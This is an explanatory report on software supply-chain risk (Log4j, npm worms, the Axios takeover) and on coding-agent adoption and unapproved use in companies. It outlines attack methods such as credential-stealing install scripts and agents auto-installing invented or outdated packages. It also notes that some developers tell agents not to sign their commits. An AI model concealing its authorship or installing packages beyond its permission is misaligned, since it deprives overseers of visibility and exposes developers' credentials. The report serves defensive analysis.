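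A company's cloud controls still apply when an agent on a developer's laptop uses the company's cloud account. If a policy prevents the developer from deleting a production database, it also prevents an agent using the developer's login from doing so, even if the company doesn't know about the agent. The policy does not protect source code and passwords stored on the laptop.

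## Open-source packages and the Log4j vulnerability

Anyone may use, read and change an open-source package for free. A developer can therefore add one to a program without a purchase review, or even the monthly charge that a rented server produced.

### What one install command brings in

A package is a bundle of code for other programs to use. npm, the registry for the JavaScript programming language, held more than 3 million of them in September 2024, as He, Vasilescu and Kästner note in *Pinning Is Futile* (2025). To add one, a developer types `npm install` and its name. The npm program finds the package in the registry, reads its list of dependencies, looks up their dependencies, and so on until it has the whole set. It then downloads everything and, by default in most versions, runs any setup scripts the packages contain.

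The package the developer named is a direct dependency. Everything that comes with it is a transitive dependency, chosen by the authors of other packages. If each package needs three others, for three levels below the first, the command installs

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 packages

and the developer chose one of them. A fourth level adds 81 more, for a total of 121. Real trees grow more slowly, because packages often share dependencies and npm tries to install a shared one only once. If only 12 different packages fill the 27 places at the bottom, the total falls from 40 to 25.

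He and colleagues found that the median GitHub project using npm had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies. Including tools used only for development and testing raised the medians to 23 and 848. Java projects have fewer direct dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025), a comparison of ten package ecosystems, gives an average of 5.4 for Maven, the main Java system, and 30.9 for npm.

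Each package adds people who could make a mistake or lose control of an account. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each package has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a malicious version, independently of the others. For a project with 161 packages, the chance of at least one such release in a year is

1 − 0.999^161 ≈ 15%

A reviewer could in principle check all 161. But npm normally records a range of acceptable versions for each package, so the same project may download different code next month.

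### How Log4j got into so many systems

Log4j is free Java software that keeps a record, or log, of what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organization. In July 2013 an outside contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere, and supplied the code. The team reviewed and accepted the code. The feature contained a serious flaw. An attacker who could get certain text into a log could make the server run the attacker's code.

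The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a US government body with members from government and industry, consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. On December 9, before Apache had released a fix, a post about the flaw appeared on WeChat. Apache moved its release up to December 10. Five days after the public disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers found more flaws, and Apache released three further upgrades by December 28, so organizations that had upgraded promptly might have to upgrade again.

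Apache could publish a fix for Log4j, but it had no way to send it to everyone who used the software because it did not know who they were. The Board found no comprehensive "customer list". Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, so a company could be running it even if none of its developers had chosen it. These embedded copies were hard to find with common scanning methods.

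Google's open-source team counted 35,863 Java packages that used vulnerable versions of Log4j, according to The Record's *Google*. Log4j was more than one level down the dependency tree in more than 80% of them, and five levels down in most, as corbet (2021) reported in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)*. This depth slows repair, because if a company's product uses package A, A uses B, and B uses Log4j, then B's maintainers may have to release a new version before A's maintainers can, and the company has to wait for both. The Google team also found that only 48% of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever received a fix, according to Security Affairs' *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*.

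### The cost of the search

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready. Few organizations were this prepared, and many depended on suppliers to tell them whether a product was affected. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of vulnerable products to help with the search, and on December 17 it ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks.

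One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, about as much as 16 people working full-time for a year. The work delayed other projects, including fixing other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

The Board learned of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had expected. The large response may have prevented worse damage. Victims may also have left attacks unreported, since few had to report them and nobody kept a central record.

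The Board concluded that someone experienced with the security implications of the new feature could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed it. An employer's usual review of a supplier would probably have missed it too, because Apache was well established and had mature procedures, which made Log4j look like a safe choice.

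The Board made 19 recommendations. It advised organizations to keep an accurate inventory of their software and to write a procedure for responding to new flaws. It asked companies that build products on open-source code to help fund that code, for instance by paying developers and security engineers. It also proposed a trial of government and industry support for maintaining critical packages. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for a decade or longer.

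### Ingredient lists and the Cyber Resilience Act

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, like the ingredients on a food label. If every product came with a complete list, a company could search its lists for Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used such lists, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies. The lists described components in different ways and often lacked version numbers, which made them hard to search automatically. The Board still recommended that developers supply them because it expected the tools to improve.

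The EU has since made ingredient lists a legal duty. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, entered into force on December 10, 2024. Under the text adopted that year, manufacturers have had a duty since September 11, 2026 to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the ingredient list, apply from December 11, 2027.

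The act requires the list to cover at least the "top-level" dependencies. A list that stopped there would have missed Log4j in most of the packages Google counted. Manufacturers do not have to publish their lists, so a buyer may still have to ask. The act does not apply to software that a company writes only for its own use, or to volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity. It makes manufacturers responsible for checking the outside components in their products, which gives them a reason to find out what their developers install.

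### The power of a registry

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 of his packages from the npm registry after the company that ran it transferred one of his package names to another firm. One of the packages, left-pad, had 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of text. Many widely used projects depended on it, usually through other packages, and their installations began to fail. The registry restored left-pad within a few hours without Koçulu's consent, and soon made it harder for authors to remove packages that others relied on.

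One person could therefore break thousands of projects, but the registry could repair them centrally. No one, including Apache, could do this for the copies of Log4j already running on companies' servers.

Tiny packages with few maintainers are still common. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains*, a 2025 analysis of npm packages, describes one called is-number, which checks whether a value is a number. It had 69 million weekly downloads, four contributors and no update in six years.

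GitHub, which owns npm, scans every new package version for malicious code. It reports more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

### Stolen accounts, from the npm worm to Axios

From 2022, npm required maintainers of its most popular packages to use a second sign-in step, such as a code from a phone, which made a stolen password less useful. But maintainers could still create access tokens for automatic releases, and anyone who stole a token could publish with it.

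In September 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, compromised more than 500 npm packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm searched a developer's computer for credentials, including GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services, and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as that developer, added itself to other packages the developer had the right to publish, and published them, so it could infect anyone who installed them.

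GitHub removed the packages and sped up its move to trusted publishing. With this method, an approved build system proves its identity to the registry for each release instead of using a long-lived token. GitHub had meant to let adoption grow on its own, according to heise online's *After major npm attack*, although the registries for Python, Ruby, Rust and .NET packages already offered the method. GitHub also planned to remove the option to skip the second sign-in step.

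Six months later, an attacker took over Axios, a package that JavaScript programs use to exchange data with web servers. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described how it happened in a post-mortem, quoted in part in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer and access to his npm credentials.

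The first malicious version of Axios appeared on March 31, 2026, at 00:21 UTC. According to Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, it differed from the previous release by a single line, which added a dependency called plain-crypto-js. All 85 of the library's source files were unchanged, so a reviewer who read only the Axios code would have found nothing wrong. During installation, the new dependency ran a script that downloaded a remote-control program.

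Outsiders noticed the problem within about 40 minutes. Users reported it on the project's page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports. Another contributor then alerted npm directly, and npm removed the bad versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared. Axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week, which at an even rate would be about 1.7 million downloads while the bad versions were available, although many of those would have been of older versions. The attack also reached installations of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, as Zheng, Tan and Lin report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

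The newer sign-in rules did not help much here. The last legitimate Axios release had come from the project's automated build system, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). The security firm Halborn wrote that the account had trusted publishing enabled but an older, long-lived token still worked. If that is right, trusted publishing gave little protection because npm still accepted the token.

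A company that checked its computers afterwards could also miss the infection. The United Nations University (UNU) warned that the malicious package left a clean-looking file behind and that npm's audit command would not detect it. Investigators had to look at network records and build logs from the hours of the attack.

### Old versions and new ones

After the attack, CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) recommended two npm settings. One stops packages from running scripts during installation. The other makes npm ignore any version published less than seven days ago. Either setting would have protected a developer who installed Axios in the normal way that night.

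Waiting to install a new version is risky when that version fixes a security flaw. A strict seven-day wait in December 2021 would have delayed the Log4j fix while attackers were trying to exploit the flaw. Developers can override the setting in an emergency, but only if they know they have the vulnerable package.

Many security guides also recommend pinning, which means asking for one exact version instead of a range. To test this, He and colleagues simulated how the dependencies of npm packages and GitHub projects would have changed over 12 months. Pinning direct dependencies did little to reduce exposure to malicious updates, because the transitive ones could still change. It could even increase exposure in projects with at least 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample, because of how npm reconciles the versions that different packages request. Pinning also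 left projects with more outdated code.

An application can record the exact version of every package in a "lock file", but package authors cannot pass their lock files on to users. In the simulations, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass on their whole set of pinned versions, the reduction could reach 75%. These simulated results suggest that a change at the registry could protect more people than the same effort by individual projects.

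A company can also set up its own registry and have developers download packages through it. The company can then block a package or impose a waiting period for everyone, and it has a record of who downloaded what. These controls work only on machines that use the registry.

### When an agent chooses the packages

A coding agent can choose a package, add it to a project and run the install command. With auto-approval on, it may do this before the developer has seen the package's name. Any installation script then runs with the developer's access, so it can read the kind of saved logins that the npm worm was written to steal.

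Researchers disagree on how often agents add packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Only 1.3% of them, about 350, added a new dependency, and 75% of those specified a version. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, used the same collection of pull requests and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, about 24,000, were additions. Singla and colleagues counted individual packages, so a few pull requests that each added many packages could account for part of the gap. The two teams probably also defined a new dependency differently.

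Singla and colleagues then checked whether the chosen versions had publicly known flaws at the time. Their sample covered 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people in 2,807 popular GitHub projects.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Added or updated packages with a known flaw | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Flawed choices for which a safe version existed | 87% | 83% |
| Flawed choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
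| Flaws fixed minus flaws introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Major upgrades are the most likely to break a program, so the agents' bad choices were harder to correct. However, Singla and colleagues caution that they did not know whether agents and people were doing similar tasks. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for the agents, which suggests that the people did more bulk updating. That could explain much of the difference in the last row. The difference in the first row is harder to dismiss but small in absolute terms, at eight more flawed choices per thousand.

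Language models also suggest packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and 104 of the invented names appeared in the answers of all five models. Outsiders registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and at least one of the resulting packages contained malware.

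Churilov tested single answers from models without tools. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can look for another. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds without an error.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested complete agents on 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. The tasks never mentioned packages, so the agents had to decide whether to use one. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table shows how often an agent that used the expected package chose something other than its latest release.

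| Package system | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions has no install command that looks up the latest version, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory. They specified version 4 of a common component when version 7 was out. For npm and Python, they mostly used commands that check the registry. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% and 22%. An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose some older versions deliberately for compatibility.

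Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that runs inside the harness and checks each requested version against the registry. If the version is outdated or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent a replacement. With YUL installed, the agents first chose an outdated release in 96 runs and ended up with the latest one in 91 of them.

This rule conflicts with CISA's advice to wait seven days. For almost three hours on March 31, 2026, the latest release of Axios was malicious. Under YUL's rule, the tool would have rejected the safe version and recommended the compromised one. Such a tool could apply a waiting period with an exception for security fixes, but someone would have to maintain the exceptions.

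Most companies review code when it is merged, and a person or an automatic scanner can reject a bad dependency then. But by that point an agent may already have installed the package and run its scripts on the developer's laptop. A check in the harness or in a company registry happens early enough to prevent that. The registry can also cover agents the company doesn't know about, as long as they download packages through it.

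## Coding agents in software teams, 2025 and 2026

Researchers have searched public code for signs of coding agents, and companies have surveyed tens of thousands of developers, so it is fairly well known how many developers use agents. Much less is known about how many use them without their employer's approval. Most surveys of unapproved AI use cover office workers in general, who mainly use chatbots, and the large surveys of developers report little about what employers have approved.

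### Traces in public code

Agents often leave traces that researchers can look for later, while code completion leaves none. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of 63 agents. They looked for files in each project and for signs in its commits (saved sets of changes), branches (separate lines of work that developers can merge later) and pull requests.

| Trace | Example | Why it may be missing |
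|---|---|---|
| Instructions or settings for an agent | A file called CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules | The developer keeps the file outside the project |
| Author or co-author of a commit | A line naming Claude as co-author | The developer turns the line off, or makes the commit by hand |
| Name of a branch | A name that starts with "copilot/" | The developer changes the prefix |
| Label on a pull request | "codex" | A script removes it |

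The sample covered active projects with at least 10 stars (marks of interest from GitHub users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and left out copies of other projects. To test for false alarms, two researchers checked about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests that the search had flagged, and found that about 1% were clear mistakes.

On February 21, 2026, 12,861 of the 128,018 projects contained an agent's file. Another 2,606 showed no such file, but their settings told the version control system to keep one out of the shared code. A further 12,951 had neither sign but did have commits or pull requests by an agent. Adding the three groups gives the low estimate:

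12,861 + 2,606 + 12,951 = 28,418 projects, or 22.20%

The high estimate allows for projects that leave no trace at all. Of the 15,467 projects in the first two groups, only 61.03% also had visible agent commits. In the others, developers either didn't let the agent sign its work or had stopped using it. If projects without agent files hide their agent commits equally often, the 12,951 are 61.03% of a larger group:

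12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

(15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 28.66%

Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. They think the true figure lies between the two estimates, and that the study is more likely to undercount agents than to overcount them. One reason is that in half of 500 projects where the share of agent commits had dropped to zero, somebody later added or changed an instruction file for an agent, which suggests that those projects still used agents.

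A project counts as an adopter if it has a single agent file or agent commit. Among projects with agent files, about a third had no visible agent commits, while in 19% agents had helped with more than one commit in five. Adoption is also measured by project rather than by developer, so a project with 60 contributors counts as an adopter if one of them uses an agent.

Adoption grew quickly by any of these measures. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, an earlier paper by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), estimated adoption at 15–20% of projects. When the team repeated the February count in early April 2026 on almost the same projects, the estimates were about four percentage points higher than in February, at between 26.46% and 32.89%.

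### How agents drop out of the count

Coding agents leave their names in different places on GitHub, so searching only commits can make a widely used agent look almost unused. In October 2025, a GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues found 2.7 million commits with Claude Code's usual email address but only 305 with Codex's. However, about 2.3 million pull requests had Codex's label.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods to search an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for commits authored by Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others had a human author and mentioned Claude in the commit message. Cursor was even harder to detect. In December 2024, 28,909 projects contained its settings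 file, but no commit named Cursor.

The thirtyfold gap does not apply to the estimates by Robbes and colleagues, which already combine files, commits and pull requests. But both studies depend on developers not removing the traces. Robbes and colleagues found that some developers wrote long instructions telling the agent not to sign its work, and others set up an automatic job to strip Codex's labels. Developers may do this for many reasons, including tidiness, so a missing signature is not evidence that a developer broke a rule.

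A company can run the same kind of search on its private code at little cost and without installing new software on anyone's laptop. The search should cover files, commit messages, branches and pull requests, because searching only for an agent's own account might find just a few percent of the agent's work. Even a thorough search detects an agent only after its changes have reached the shared code, and it misses developers who use one only to explore a database or fix a server.

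### Projects started since August 2025

In a follow-up study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) applied the same methods to 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025, and estimated that between 71.83% and 76.15% had adopted agents. In 41% of the new projects with agent files, agents had visibly helped with more than a fifth of the commits, compared with 21% of the older ones.

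The new sample probably exaggerates the difference. To qualify, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. As a hypothetical example, if half of 1,000 new projects use agents, and 30% of those but only 10% of the rest grow large enough to qualify, the sample will contain 150 projects with agents and 50 without. Adoption in the sample would then be 75%, close to the published estimate, although the true rate is 50%. Robbes and colleagues raise this possible bias and point out that agents would still be remarkably common among the most active new projects.

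There are also signs of hidden agent work. The median commit that appeared to be written by a person added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. The researchers doubt that people suddenly began writing three times as much per commit, and suspect that many of these commits came from agents that left no signature.

These results are weaker evidence about employees than their size suggests. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, and developers who build such tools independently have no employer whose permission they need. One developer had 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft had in the same sample.

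Even in a company's public code, traces of a coding agent don't show whether the company had approved it. A CLAUDE.md file looks the same whether the firm bought a license for everyone or one programmer paid for a private subscription. Of 52 new Microsoft projects in the sample, 63% had agent files, which shows that people used agents on Microsoft's code but not who had agreed to it.

Companies also keep most of their code private. Robbes and colleagues expect adoption to be higher in private code than in open source, because agents can cost hundreds of dollars a month or more to run and employers may pay for them. Spending on that scale probably ends up in a company's budget eventually, as it does with rented servers.

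### What developers report

Surveys can reach people whose code is private. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals for *Agents on a leash*. The survey found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%.

JetBrains, which makes programming editors, surveyed larger groups. Its *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* draws on responses from more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses a survey that ran from May to July and had more than 15,000 participants. Stack Overflow's full annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), followed in October with 30,903 responses.

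| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, January 2026 | Over 10,000 professional developers | 90% regularly used some AI tool for programming; 18% used Claude Code |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | 59% used agents, 37% daily |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers | 90% used coding agents at least weekly, 68% daily; 39% used Claude Code |

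Growth alone can't explain the gap between Stack Overflow's 59% in April and JetBrains' 90% a few weeks later. Stack Overflow's respondents included students, researchers and executives, while JetBrains reported only on people who program in their jobs. JetBrains also counted any use of agents "in one form or another", so its 90% includes people who use them very little. In a second report from the same survey, JetBrains (2026) estimated that about 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand and that agents generate around 10% of this group's code.

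The increase from 31% to 59% also deserves some caution, because the share of respondents who used no AI at all rose over the same period, from 14% to 21%. A difference between the two samples seems a more likely explanation for that rise than people giving up on AI.

Neither Stack Overflow nor JetBrains surveys a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Until 2025, the survey asked about AI tools in the "development process", but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". JetBrains recruited for its January survey mostly through Instagram ads that did not mention AI, set quotas for each region and weighted the answers. This design is better for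 measuring AI use, though people who click on an ad are still volunteers.

Stack Overflow and JetBrains both have a commercial interest in high adoption. Stack Overflow offers a product that feeds company knowledge to AI systems, and JetBrains has its own coding agent and a system for managing agents. However, JetBrains reported that only 9% of developers used its own AI tools in mid-2026, a figure it is unlikely to have invented for marketing.

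Surveys give a more believable picture of each agent's popularity than the traces agents leave on GitHub. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 225.8 million commits and pull requests by agents on public GitHub up to December 1, 2026, and attributed 83% of them to Claude Code. In the mid-2026 JetBrains survey, usage was 39% for Claude Code and 16% for Codex. Much of Claude Code's apparent dominance on GitHub arises because it signs commits, while Amplifying can count Codex only in pull requests, each of which may contain many commits.

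### How closely developers watch their agents

In April, 63% of Stack Overflow's respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The remaining large minority may be less strict. The answers also rely on people's memory of their habits. Logs held by the companies that make the agents are better evidence because they record what users actually approve.

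According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who developed software with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The second use is more worrying for an employer, but the 20% measures only which tasks people give to AI, and an agent can have much wider access than its task requires.

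In the April survey, 50% of senior executives and 52% of software architects reported using agents every day, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and the server side of an application. The groups of executives and architects were presumably small, but the result is still evidence against the idea that programmers adopted agents without their managers' knowledge. At Amazon and Meta, management promoted agents.

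### Company size and the purchasing department

Company size should make little difference to which agent developers use if they choose their own tools, but if purchasing departments still decide, large companies should be more likely to favor products from their existing suppliers.

In January 2026, JetBrains found that 29% of developers used GitHub Copilot at work, but 40% did so in companies with more than 5,000 employees. Because the 29% includes those large companies, the real contrast is greater. If about a fifth of the respondents worked in large companies, which is close to the share in Stack Overflow's survey, use in the remaining companies was

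(29 − 0.2 × 40) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 26%

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found a stronger split by firm size in a 2026 survey. Claude Code reached 75% in the smallest firms, while Copilot reached 56% in the largest. Both figures may be high because the newsletter's readers probably follow new tools more closely than most programmers, but that does not explain why the favorite tool changes with firm size.

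Copilot has advantages in large companies. It comes from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so many firms already have a contract, a completed security review and company accounts. It is also older than most of its rivals. A firm that bought licenses in 2023 would still show up as a Copilot user in 2026, even if its developers would now choose something else. The surveys do not distinguish firms that still have Copilot because they bought it early from firms whose purchasing departments refuse other agents.

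Differences between industries fit the same pattern. In the April survey, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and financial services, 35% in government and 17% in energy. Banks have more regulators and older systems than financial technology companies. The survey had 1,100 respondents across at least 13 industries, so some of these percentages may be based on a few dozen people.

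One contrary result comes from the first GitHub study, in which Robbes and colleagues found agent files about 42% more often in the public projects of 20 established organizations than in the whole sample. The difference had disappeared in the newer projects. These organizations include Microsoft and Google, which sell agents, so they are a poor guide to companies that don't, such as insurers.

Company purchasing decisions therefore still seem to influence which agent people use at work, but they have been less effective at keeping people on the agent the company chose. Between January and mid-2026, Copilot's share among all developers in the JetBrains surveys fell from 29% to 21%, while Claude Code's rose from 18% to 39% and Codex's from 3% to 16%. Some of this change must have gone through purchasing departments, since companies can buy new licenses in a few months. JetBrains has not published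 how many developers switched before seeking approval, and may not have asked.

### How much of the use is unapproved?

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, collects several commonly cited figures on AI use across the whole workforce. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of those users brought their own tools, which works out to about 59% of all knowledge workers. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 70% of employees who used AI relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer, while 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy.

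These three numbers measure different things, and none of them is the share of people using an unapproved tool, though articles on shadow AI often treat them that way. Some employers allow employees to bring their own tools, and a free public tool may be on the company's approved list. An employee can also break policy with an approved tool, for instance by giving it a customer file that the rules exclude.

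Another weakness of the policy question is that it depends on a policy existing. In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, also cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, only 37% of organizations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. At a firm without such a policy, even reckless use may not count as a violation. If the firm then writes its first policy, the number of violations jumps even though nobody has changed what they do.

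Employees may also not know the rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) examined eleven teams in one software organization and compared how often people used AI with whether they knew of a policy. The 65 complete questionnaires on this point could not establish whether a policy existed or whether anyone had broken it, and the study does not claim that they did. In interviews, some people were unsure whether they could use sensitive work information with AI tools, so their answers to a survey about unapproved use would have been guesses.

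The surveys probably miss some use of AI because people hide it. In the Microsoft and LinkedIn study, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 61% of respondents in the global study had avoided revealing when they used it. However, Microsoft sells approved tools, which gives it an interest in reporting alarming numbers.

IBM's study is the main source on the cost of shadow AI. It reported that one organization in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and that organizations with a lot of it paid $670,000 more per breach on average. IBM samples only organizations that have already had a breach, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to companies in general. The $670,000 is a difference between two groups of companies, and those with many unapproved tools may also have weaker security overall or more data to lose, either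 of which would raise the cost of a breach regardless of AI. IBM sells security and AI management software, which gives it a reason to prefer attributing the extra cost to shadow AI.

In 2023 Samsung found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. They needed only a web browser to bypass approval. Samsung then banned generative AI tools for its staff, but the ban could not retrieve the code they had already uploaded. The case involved programmers' work but not agents.

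#### Evidence on developers and agents

Stack Overflow came closest to asking about approval of agents when it asked in its April survey whether IT or information security policy was a barrier to using them. Among full-stack developers, 63% disagreed, as did 60% of architects and 50% of senior executives. These percentages are approximate because they come from text descriptions of the survey's charts, which contain mistakes elsewhere (the figures for students mostly repeat those for engineering managers).

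A developer could disagree for at least three reasons. The employer may have approved an agent, it may have no policy, or it may have a policy that the developer ignores. The first is good for security and the third is bad, but the survey answer is the same in all three cases. Self-employed developers make the answers even harder to interpret. In the 2026 annual survey, 10.5% of those who gave the size of their organization worked alone, and another 17% worked in firms with fewer than 20 people, where approval may be just an informal conversation.

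There is also some evidence against widespread secret use of agents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people who work in critical infrastructure. They described a lot of informal AI use across teams and roles, including occasional help with code, but did not report hidden agents or other autonomous systems. Critical infrastructure may be an unusually cautious field, as the 17% daily use in energy suggests, and interviewees may not know what their colleagues run in a terminal. Still, the interviews don't support the assumption that unapproved agents are as common as unapproved chatbots.

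A company can roughly estimate the minimum number of its developers who use agents it did not supply by comparing use with licenses. Suppose a firm has 1,000 developers and 900 of them use an agent every week, the same share as in the JetBrains survey. If the firm has supplied agents to 750 of them, at least 150 use one it did not supply. The number could be as high as 900, because developers with a supplied agent can also use another. Finding out how many do so requires checking devices, network traffic or code.

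Coding agents have become normal at work, and some of their use is almost certainly unapproved. The data do not support a single percentage of unapproved use for developers as a group, and surveys of office workers are a weak basis for estimating it.

### Do approved alternatives help?

The usual advice, which the NCSC shares, is to offer staff approved tools. This makes sense where an unapproved tool meets a need that approved tools don't. Participants in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, for example, asked for tools suitable for sensitive information and for more training.

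People often repeat the claim that approved tools reduce unapproved use by 89%. Establishing that figure would require measuring unapproved use before and after the approved tool arrived, with a method employees could not evade, and ideally comparing the result with similar teams that had not received the tool. A drop in self-reported use would not be enough, because companies usually announce rules when they introduce an official tool, which gives employees more reason to hide unapproved use.

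The interviews in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* point to a smaller effect. Informal AI use began before there were rules for it and continued after approved alternatives became available, though the interviews cannot show how much it fell in between. The global survey of 48,000 people is consistent with this. In that survey, 70% used free public tools and 42% used their employer's, so at least 12% used both. Haag and co-authors also doubted that a better official system would end older kinds of shadow IT.

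An approved coding agent removes the temptation to use unapproved ones only while it is about as good as the alternatives, and developers' preferences have changed quickly. In April–June 2025, roughly 3% of developers in the JetBrains surveys used Claude Code at work, and a year later 39% did. Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12% within about six months. A company that chose its agent carefully in mid-2025 could find a year later that its developers wanted a different one. GitLab's security assessments are valid for 12 months, which is long for a market that changes this quickly.

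Approving several agents at once would reduce this problem, but it would require more reviews and give more suppliers access to the company's code. Some products let a firm change the model or agent while keeping the same editor and accounts. JetBrains, for example, sells a system for managing agents from several suppliers. Such products could shorten the wait for a new agent, provided the security team reviews each one rather than assuming everything on the platform is safe.

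An approved agent can be worth buying even if it replaces little of the unapproved use, because the company gains accounts it can close, settings it can enforce and logs for at least part of the work. To find out whether unapproved use has shrunk, the company could give the agent to half of its teams first, then search both halves' code and network records from before and after the rollout for signs of other agents. The experiment would take a few months, and any large firm already buying licenses in stages could run it.

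## OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through workplaces in early 2026

Most of the agents in those surveys come from companies that can close a user's account. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can write and run code, read email, organize files and act in its user's online accounts. It became famous in late January 2026, and by the end of the month at least two companies had told their staff not to use it.

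### From weekend project to foundation

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, on November 24, 2025, as a weekend project. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), it ran on Mac computers, received instructions over WhatsApp and passed them to Anthropic's model Claude. It drew modest attention for two months. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw two days later.

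OpenClaw gained 60,000 GitHub stars in four days. On March 3 it passed 250,000 and became the most-starred software project on the site. Later that month, interest surged in China, where the media called it the "lobster craze", a play on the claw in the name.

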